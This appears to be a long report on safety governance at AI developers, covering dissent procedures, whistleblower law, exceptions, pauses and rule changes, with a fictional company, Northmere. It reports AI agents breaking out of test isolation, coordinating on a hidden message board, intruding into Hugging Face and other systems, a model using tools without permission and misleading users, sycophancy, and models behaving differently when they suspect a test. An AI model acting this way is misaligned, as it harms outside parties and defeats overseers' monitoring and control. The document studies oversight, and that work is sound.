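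### Shares that outweigh any bonus

These arrangements matter less as a company's share price rises. If the head of product's $4 million in shares became worth $40 million, a four-week delay would cost them $800,000, and the same $2 million of deferred pay would lower the threshold only from 4% to 3.6%. Amodei holds about 240.6 million Anthropic shares, according to Mint's *IPO*. At $17.66 each, the price Anthropic used for its February options, they are worth about $4.2 billion, so a 2% change comes to $85 million, about 60 times his annual salary.

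A company can let staff sell some of their shares before a listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the holdings of people with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million each. Staff who sell lose less money from a delay, but they also keep the proceeds if an accident follows. Pledging shares to charity goes further because staff won't spend the money themselves, though they may still badly want their chosen charity to have it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic plans to issue employees special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

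Northmere compensates its senior people for three quarters of what a safety delay costs them, using a fixed scale to avoid arguments about share prices. For 20 people with $4 million each, compensation for a four-week delay costs the company $1.2 million. The decision record has to name the test or safeguard that the extra time will produce, so a team that is only running late doesn't qualify.

The same formula would pay Amodei about $64 million for waiting a month, which no board could defend to its shareholders. He and his colleagues did postpone a training run this autumn without any such payment, so holdings that large don't determine every decision. But a company can't adjust a founder's pay enough to offset the money lost by delaying, so it has to rely on someone else's veto.

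## Recording objections and protecting the people who raise them

The head of testing and the board committee can each veto a major release at Northmere, but neither will unless somebody tells them something is wrong. The researcher who found the six failures and her manager could each have said nothing.

In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker.

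Large meetings can make this worse. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a "volunteer's dilemma" in 1985. Several people notice the same fault, and any one of them can report it at a personal cost c. If nobody does, each of them loses a larger amount v. Someone who waits for the others loses v only if the other n − 1 people also stay silent. If everyone behaves alike, each person's chance of staying silent, q, settles where speaking and waiting cost the same:

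q<sup>n−1</sup> = c ÷ v

If each of n people who notice a fault stays silent with probability q, the chance that nobody speaks is q<sup>n</sup>. Suppose speaking would harm each person a quarter as much as everyone's silence would. Someone who notices the fault alone will always report it, but the chance that nobody does is 6% with two people, 18% with five, and 21% with ten. Real people care about more than harm to themselves, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they are a good reason to ask each reviewer by name instead of asking the group.

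### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints stiffened in the cold. Hot gas had leaked badly past them on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), and forecasters now expected temperatures below freezing.

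One NASA manager on the conference call said the recommendation appalled him, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers took a break and conferred in private, and the most senior of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend a launch without polling the engineers who had argued against it. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning a joint leaked, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The senior officials who gave the final approval had never heard about the argument.

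Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission that NASA's reviews normally required people to prove that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. They couldn't, partly because they had prepared their case in a few hours and left out most of the flights whose rings had come back undamaged. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed all the earlier flights and put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at that temperature at 13% or more.

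When evidence is ambiguous, whoever has to prove their case loses. Six failures in 400 tasks are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate from about 0.6% to 3.2%. If Northmere's limit is 1%, the researcher can't prove that the model is above it, and the head of product can't prove that it is below. Marsh therefore decides the outcome when she decides which of them has to prove their case.

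NASA repeated the mistake before the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing another seven people. Investigators found that engineers worried about damage to its wing had been expected to show that the damage was dangerous. NASA now has a formal procedure for dissent, in which the two sides write up their disagreement together and take it to the next level of management.

### A procedure for dissent

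Northmere's procedure has five steps:

1. Before Marsh gives her own view, each person she must consult writes down whether they would release the model, the strongest reason not to, and what evidence would change their mind. "No objection" counts only if somebody writes it.
2. An objector describes what could go wrong and how someone could check. If the worry is still vague, a tester helps the objector turn it into a check.
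3. The decision owner replies in writing within two days, accepting the objection, accepting part of it, or rejecting it with reasons. The servers will not accept the owner's signature while an objection has no reply.
4. An objector who finds the reply inadequate can take it to someone outside the launch, who has two more days. For major releases, this is the board committee's staff. For smaller ones, which the head of product owns, it is Marsh.
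5. The decision record, which already holds the objections and replies, also has an entry for what each objection changed. That can be the outcome, the safeguards, the tests or nothing. Three months later the owner adds whether the objection proved right.

Psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s support having reviewers write down their views before they discuss them. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. People went along with the group about a third of the time, but only about an eighth of the time when they wrote their answers privately. Judging a model is much harder than comparing lines, so reviewers may be even more inclined to follow a confident chief executive.

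Nobody at Northmere may hold a wrong objection against the person who made it. If releasing a faulty model is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, an objection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. When the chance is just above 5%, about 19 of every 20 objections will be wrong, so a reviewer who is always right is probably objecting too rarely.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

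On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon noticed that the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that, to please users, the model not only flattered them but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

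The standard tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and similar subjects had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare reactions, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model.

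Experienced OpenAI staff also talk to each model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers worried about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good scores and a few testers' concerns, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

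The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test also measured thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained on those ratings was likely to do well on it. The uneasy testers may therefore have been the only independent check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who gave a different explanation, pointing to the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

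OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system message late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now formally block a launch. The company committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of even minor updates. These changes are substantial, and OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its behaviour. But the published rules don't entitle a tester to a written reply or an appeal, so leadership can still decide how serious testers' concerns must be to block a launch.

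At Northmere, a tester who thought a model "felt off" would get help turning that impression into a test. In about a day, for example, they could show the model 100 bad business plans twice, once as a stranger's work and once as the user's own, and compare its verdicts.

### Reporting outside the line of command

The dissent procedure is for people involved in the release. An engineer elsewhere in the company, or a tester whose manager is the problem, needs another way to raise an objection.

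Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Its board receives an update every three months on all such reports, including those that investigators could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a serious safety risk. Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees its unredacted risk reports, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important. However, the reporting channel covers only breaches, so an objection to a launch that was unwise but followed every rule would not qualify.

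OpenAI runs an Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports and lets the company's compliance team reply without learning who sent them. OpenAI revised the line's rules in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Under the earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), people who gave their names when raising general concerns might get feedback, decided case by case. The compliance team now tells people who report a safety concern when it has finished reviewing it, even if they reported anonymously. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

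OpenAI has stricter procedures for handling reports of misconduct than for handling safety concerns. Someone who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two working days and an update within 30 days. Safety concerns have no response deadline and do not lead to a formal investigation. Instead, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can escalate the concern to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. This is a sensible role for a hotline, which can't remake every launch decision, but it will probably do little for an employee who believes leadership knew all the facts and chose badly.

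In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added a procedure for incidents. Employees can flag any case in which a model did something its developers did not intend, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate, The Indian Express reported. Employees can also ask for a case to be published, but technical staff make that decision, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six working days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, but there is no timetable for complex cases.

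Outside pressure played a large part in this. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki that spring and that officials knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. The earliest of the six cases it published with the new procedure dated from October 2025, so the public waited about 11 months to hear of it. The new deadlines are a great improvement for simple cases, but the worst incidents are likely to be complex. Northmere therefore publishes a short notice within 12 working days that a serious case exists, even if it can't yet explain what happened.

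### What the law protects

| Law | People it protects | Reports it covers | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes |
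| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to specific dangers | No |

SB 53 protects staff who report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The monthly updates partly make up for the lack of a deadline in OpenAI's policy. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

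That shift in the burden of proof is valuable because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone. SB 53 might not help in a case like hers, because it protects safety warnings only about catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

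The EU directive requires a company to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Staff may go straight to a regulator, but if they go to the press, the directive protects them only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

No federal law in the United States specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do so, and defines a security vulnerability broadly as any lapse that could allow someone to steal AI technology. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Older laws give some protection to employees of listed companies, now including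 Anthropic, who report suspected securities fraud, such as misleading investors about safety.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI's exit papers for departing employees contained a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke about the Bing tests in India, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

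OpenAI backed down in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported the terms. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. The threat could have silenced people even if the company never carried it out, and there is no way to know how many warnings it prevented.

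In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws mostly cover lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Anthropic acknowledged that summer that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and told those who had signed such agreements that they could raise safety concerns. Anthropic now promises in its scaling policy that no such clause will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

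A private company can also pressure former staff by deciding who may sell shares and when. Northmere's contracts therefore give former staff the same right to sell as current staff, and nobody has to stay silent to keep vested shares.

### Anonymity, secrecy and resignation

Anonymity offers little protection in a small team. About five people at Northmere have read the transcripts of the six failures, and only one of them ran the test, so Marsh could easily guess from the content of an anonymous report who had sent it. Sending the raw results automatically to the board committee's engineers, as Northmere does, protects the researcher better. The engineers can raise the problem themselves, and nobody can tell whether the researcher spoke to them first.

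Confidentiality also prevents people from getting advice. The researcher may not know whether a model calling a task artificial is an oddity or a warning sign, and her contract forbids her to show the transcripts to a friend at a university. OpenAI's staff may go to any public authority without telling the company first, but its policy treats leaking to the press as misconduct. Public authorities are poorly suited to helping someone who is still unsure whether there is a problem. Northmere pays for an outside lawyer and an outside AI researcher, both bound to secrecy, whom any employee can consult without the company learning who called.

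Some people resign over their objections. Windows Central (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, left in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about priorities that included security, monitoring and safety. Resignations attract attention because the person gives up a salary, unvested shares and any say in the next decision. The company also loses the employee most likely to object next time. A board should therefore ask any departing safety employee, without their former manager in the room, whether they had objected to anything and what reply they got.

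### Delay and leaks

Managers reasonably worry that open dissent slows work and spreads secrets. Northmere's deadlines limit the delay. An objection can hold up a release for at most four days, two for the owner's reply and two for someone outside the launch, unless that person finds a reason to wait longer. If Northmere gets 30 objections a year that each take three hours to write and answer, and six go further and take another 16 hours each, the total is 186 hours, about a tenth of one employee's working year. The deadlines also stop reviewers from blocking a release by raising one question after another.

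Secrecy is the harder problem, because a full account of an objection may describe exactly how to make a model misbehave. Northmere lets only the people involved in a release read the full record, and other staff see a summary. Anthropic is willing to show unredacted risk reports to 200 or more people, which suggests that a developer with very valuable secrets can share them fairly widely. Bad channels for raising objections also increase the risk of leaks, since someone who gets no answer inside the company has more reason to go to a journalist.

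### An objection to Marsh's pass mark

At Northmere, the heads of testing and product had both received replies to their objections by 8 May, when Marsh signed the decision record. The head of product still thought that six in 400 was noise but decided not to appeal, and the record includes that too.

The researcher then reads the record and objects to the pass mark. Marsh has ruled out releasing the agent if it fails 20 or more of the 3,000 tasks in the larger test. But in some of the six earlier failures, the model had written that the setup looked artificial. Suppose it recognises 1,000 of the new tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in them, then fails 18 of the other 2,000. It would pass, although 18 failures in 2,000 tasks are too many to show that its failure rate on realistic tasks is below 1%.

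Marsh rejects the objection on 10 May. She replies that the new tasks are more realistic, and that if she changes a pass mark two days after signing it, the head of product can ask her to change it back. Both are fair points. The researcher isn't satisfied, so the question goes to the board committee's engineers.

On 12 May the engineers suggest keeping Marsh's pass mark and adding a second. The testers will separately count the tasks in which the model gives no sign of suspecting a test. To pass, the model must also have a failure rate below 1% on those tasks, established with the same 95% confidence. If there are 2,000 of them, it can fail at most 11. The engineers don't know how the test is going, because the testers keep the results sealed until the 25th, and a second condition can only make the agent harder to release. Marsh accepts the suggestion. The chat product goes on sale on 14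 May as planned, and Marsh records that the objection changed the test.

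## Handling exceptions, pauses and rule changes under launch pressure

By 12 May Northmere has a signed decision, a reply to every objection and two pass marks for the agent. Someone in a hurry can still get round all of these without breaking a rule. They can ask Marsh to waive a condition, cut a test short, restart something a colleague stopped, or change the rule itself. Such requests usually come with a good reason and a deadline, so a company should decide in advance how to answer them.

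| How a control gives way | Northmere's procedure |
|---|---|
| Somebody waives a condition | A written exception with an expiry date, which someone senior to the decision owner must approve |
| Somebody shortens a test | The same written exception, and the testers recalculate the pass mark |
| Somebody restarts a stopped activity | As much evidence as the first approval needed, and two signatures |
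| Somebody rewrites the rule | Notice, the board committee's consent, and no effect on a model already under review |

### Exceptions that expire

An exception is recorded permission to proceed when a condition has not been met. A company needs some exceptions because test equipment breaks and a sensible rule can fit a particular case badly, but the danger is that people get used to them.

In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches after hot gas damaged a ring in one of the booster joints. The manager of the booster project then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Each waiver covered a single flight, but the same manager could grant the next. The presidential commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

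Northmere therefore gives each exception an expiry date and requires a more senior approver. The chief executive approves exceptions for smaller releases, which the head of product owns, and the board committee approves them for major ones. Each request must include the condition, the reason for the exception, a substitute safeguard, and what happens if the condition is still unmet on the expiry date. Northmere can renew an exception only once. After that, it either meets the condition or changes the rule through a slower procedure.

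The number of exceptions in force depends on how long they last. If Northmere grants 24 a year and each lasts 30 days, about two are in force at any time. If they never expire, 72 will be in force after three years, and few people will remember why they were granted.

Exceptions also add up in a way that no single approver sees. Suppose a model has to pass five independent checks, each of which catches half of dangerous faults. About 3% of those faults get past all five checks. If one check is waived, about 6% get through, and if two are waived, 12.5% do. The person who approves the second exception sees only one missing check out of five, so Northmere's form lists every other exception that applies to the same model.

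### Shortening a test

Shortening a test changes what its result means, even though it looks like a smaller concession than skipping the test. Northmere's larger permission test has 3,000 tasks and takes three weeks, so a 1,000-task version would take one week and finish three days before the launch.

If the testers cut the pass mark in proportion, from 19 failures in 3,000 tasks to six in 1,000, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time, which is Northmere's limit, would pass about 13% of the time instead of 2%. If they keep the original 95% confidence instead, they can allow only three failures in 1,000 tasks. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well inside the limit, would then pass only about one time in four, down from seven in eight on the full test. The head of product would probably rather wait for the full test than use the short one at 95% confidence.

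### Eight weeks of decisions at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that went on to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI set out the dates in a technical report on 26 August, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) added some explanation the same day.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have | The work continued |
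| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 5 July | A shared service had crashed under the agents' activity. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and began repairs |
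| 7 July | The team had blocked the weaknesses it knew about | The hacking tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, about a day after the restart, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, roughly eight weeks after the first sighting.

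On 27 June, the on-call staff had to decide on partial evidence whether to stop a colleague's test, and no published rule told them what to do if they were unsure. Their judgement is easier to criticise in hindsight. The test was supposed to make agents behave like hackers, so a responder who traced a strange alert to it probably had what looked like an innocent explanation. But the agents were also meant to work separately, and a message board between them was a sign that the isolation had failed.

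The restart is harder to defend. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, but its own responders had identified the board eight days before, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI repaired the software and put the research model that had taken part in June back into the same kind of test. Nobody seems to have asked why the agents kept trying. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in.

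The company also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

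OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on blame. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post says they "should have". Neither includes a finished review of how staff handled the warnings. The 91-page outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research does little to fill this gap, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period starts on the day of the restart and leaves out the sighting in May and the advice of 27 June.

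Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". In one such case, which came to light later, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal without permission on 18 June. OpenAI found out on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI has apologised for how it handled this.

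### What a restart should need

Whoever wants to restart an activity usually has a fix in hand and a backlog of delayed work, and nobody feels obliged to prove that the fix is enough. Northmere puts that burden on the person who asks. A restart needs the evidence that the first approval needed, gathered again, and a note that answers four questions:

- What did the model do, and why did it do it?
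- Who else in the company has seen anything similar? Every on-call team answers in writing.
- Which test fails without the fix and passes with it?
- Which other activities rely on the assumption that failed?

One person can stop an activity, but restarting it requires signatures from both the owner of the original decision and someone who has a veto over that decision and did not design the fix.

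The second question would have helped OpenAI most in July, because the company already had the answer. The third takes more work, but OpenAI has done something close to it. When a long-running model misbehaved in limited internal use, OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. On 27 June the default was to continue. When its monitors now raise a highest-priority alert, they page safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, though it has not published the names or roles.

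Stopping by default takes time away from testing. If Northmere had four such alerts a week, nearly all of them false, and lost two hours to each, it would lose about eight hours of testing a week. That is a small loss, provided that staff don't respond to the false alerts by making the monitor less sensitive. For this reason, Northmere treats a change to the monitor as a rule change.

### The pauses of 2026

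OpenAI stopped a good deal of work after the break-in.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| All training and use of the research model behind most of the July break-in | From 25 July |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
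| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August, restarting one workload at a time |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, after an incident on 20 September | Eleven days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, in that version |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two causes for the August pauses, the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached that level, and published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to resume on 18 August, with safety work first in the queue.

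OpenAI has not said how much money any of this cost. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as covering only some aspects of training, so it was narrower than the headlines suggested. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI restarted its largest run before it had finished rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting. It may have had that evidence by 28 August, but outsiders can't tell what persuaded it.

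Responders also struggled to find everything they wanted to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work on the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI is therefore building a tool that can find and halt tests across the whole company by workload, agent or type of test. It also wants tests to end automatically if the people paged don't answer.

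On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot service that its environment should have blocked. Staff needed two and a half hours to shut down the run after a person began reviewing it, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. Some alerts had also misled reviewers. Mediafax reports that when an agent didn't find the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes took this to mean that it hadn't got out of its environment.

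OpenAI responded better to this incident than it had in July. Its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the model did reach the internet, the company stopped the run and then paused tool use for all its most capable models, because they depended on the same controls. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company would not resume until it had confirmed the fix and done more adversarial testing. It also chose to start a new run instead of returning the model involved to training, whereas in July it had repaired a service and sent the same model back.

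The pause on GPT-6.1 Astra was different because nothing had gone wrong outside the laboratory. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that OpenAI confirmed the day before its annual developer conference that it would not release the model. In tests, the model had tried to use a tool or service without permission, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that OpenAI may use the model's base for further training. A hold on one version can therefore end with a successor a few weeks later, as this one did, and the successor needs its own full review.

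OpenAI has not named the person who decided any of these pauses. The on-call staff gave the advice on 27 June, and Saachi Jain explained the GPT-6.1 decision, but that does not show she made it. The two delays that the Safety and Security Committee formally requested came earlier, since its chair testified about them in May. Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but it postponed a training run a few months later.

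### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company that finds pausing too expensive can also rewrite the rule that calls for it. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards before going further if a model reached certain levels of capability, and to pause if it could not. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

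Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that better models were available before the studies finished. Second, government action had been slow. Third, some safeguards at higher levels, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to achieve.

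Anthropic also argues that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals and loses its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also saw that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a level, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They point out that the promise always had an escape clause. The first version limited the clause to an extreme emergency, and the second extended it to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't carry out. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models in internal use, and note that Anthropic has not weakened any existing safeguard.

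Their criticisms are still serious. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, because that no longer breaks a public commitment. A pause would also have been a costly signal that might have moved governments to act, and a report that calls the risk too high while defending the release will not have that effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. They suggest that Anthropic could have added easy commitments of its own, such as requiring board approval for any model above a set capability level.

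### When one company's pause reduces risk

The argument that a lone pause is useless can be right or wrong, depending on two numbers. Suppose a company pauses a product, and a share d of its customers' use moves to rivals whose models are m times as dangerous per use. Counting only this effect, the pause reduces total risk when

d × m < 1

If 80% of the use moves to equally dangerous models, the pause still removes 20% of the risk that the company was adding. If the rivals' models are twice as dangerous, the pause increases that risk by 60%. The company loses the argument for continuing if there is a good chance that rivals or governments will follow its example. Let s be the chance that rivals pause too, so that no use moves. The condition becomes

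(1 − s) × d × m < 1

If 80% move to models twice as dangerous, the pause is worthwhile when s is above 37.5%. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the safety research that a company might lose by falling behind. But it shows what a company should have to estimate before using the argument. The company that wants to release the model supplies all three numbers, which is a conflict of interest.

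The argument is much weaker for tests inside a company. When OpenAI stopped its hacking tests in July, the danger to Hugging Face ended, no customers moved to a rival, and no rival ran extra tests to replace them. A long halt in training could still cause a company to lose its lead, but a halt of two weeks or 11 days is unlikely to.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar argument to its *Preparedness Framework*, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would even consider releasing a model at the Critical level if a rival had already released a similar one.

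When OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements in response to a rival, it said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Without that last condition, two companies with the same clause could each cite the other and take turns lowering their requirements. The condition stops either from dropping below the other's level, but both could still drop to just above the level of the least careful company in the market.

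Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the change a race to the bottom, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it to mean that none of the company's safety promises were fixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company was quietly reducing its commitments but was glad that it had updated the framework at all. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping a risk from their rules just as their models approached it. The same update removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tests for before release. OpenAI instead relies on its terms of service and later monitoring to address it.

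OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The clause's weakness is that the company judges its rival's safeguards from outside while it is losing customers to the rival's product. Anthropic has a better rule, which requires both its board and its trustees to approve such an argument. A company could also require public evidence of the rival's safeguards and let the adjustment expire after a few months.

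### Revising a rule or abandoning it

Safety frameworks have to change, because the people who wrote them in 2023 could not foresee the models of 2026. But a company has abandoned a rule, not just revised it, if readers can no longer tell what result would make the company stop, even if the new document is longer. Changes made when no model is near the limit are also less suspicious than changes made during a review.

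By the first standard, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause and revised most of the rest. It did so openly and gave its reasons, which was more honest than making a quiet exception. The record on timing is mixed. Anthropic says it acted before reaching the higher levels, but also that some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds and that it could not tell whether they had passed them.

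OpenAI's current rewrite of its framework looks more like a revision, and probably a stricter one, but it came late. Not For Private Gain points out that the company intended to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before they were specified, so staff had to work out its safeguards during the launch. The advocacy groups also note that the promise to stop developing a Critical model until safeguards are ready is in the *Preparedness Framework* but not in the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which California can enforce.

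The law does little to slow rule changes before a launch. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a rule and release a model before explaining the change.

Northmere gives staff and the board committee 30 days' notice of a rule change, and the committee has to agree to it. A looser rule applies only to models whose test plan the head of testing signs after the change. A stricter rule can apply at once, which is why Marsh could add a second pass mark to a test that was already running. A model will sometimes be held to a rule that everyone now thinks is wrong, and the owner can then ask for an exception. The exception has a name and an expiry date, and the rule stays in place for the next model.

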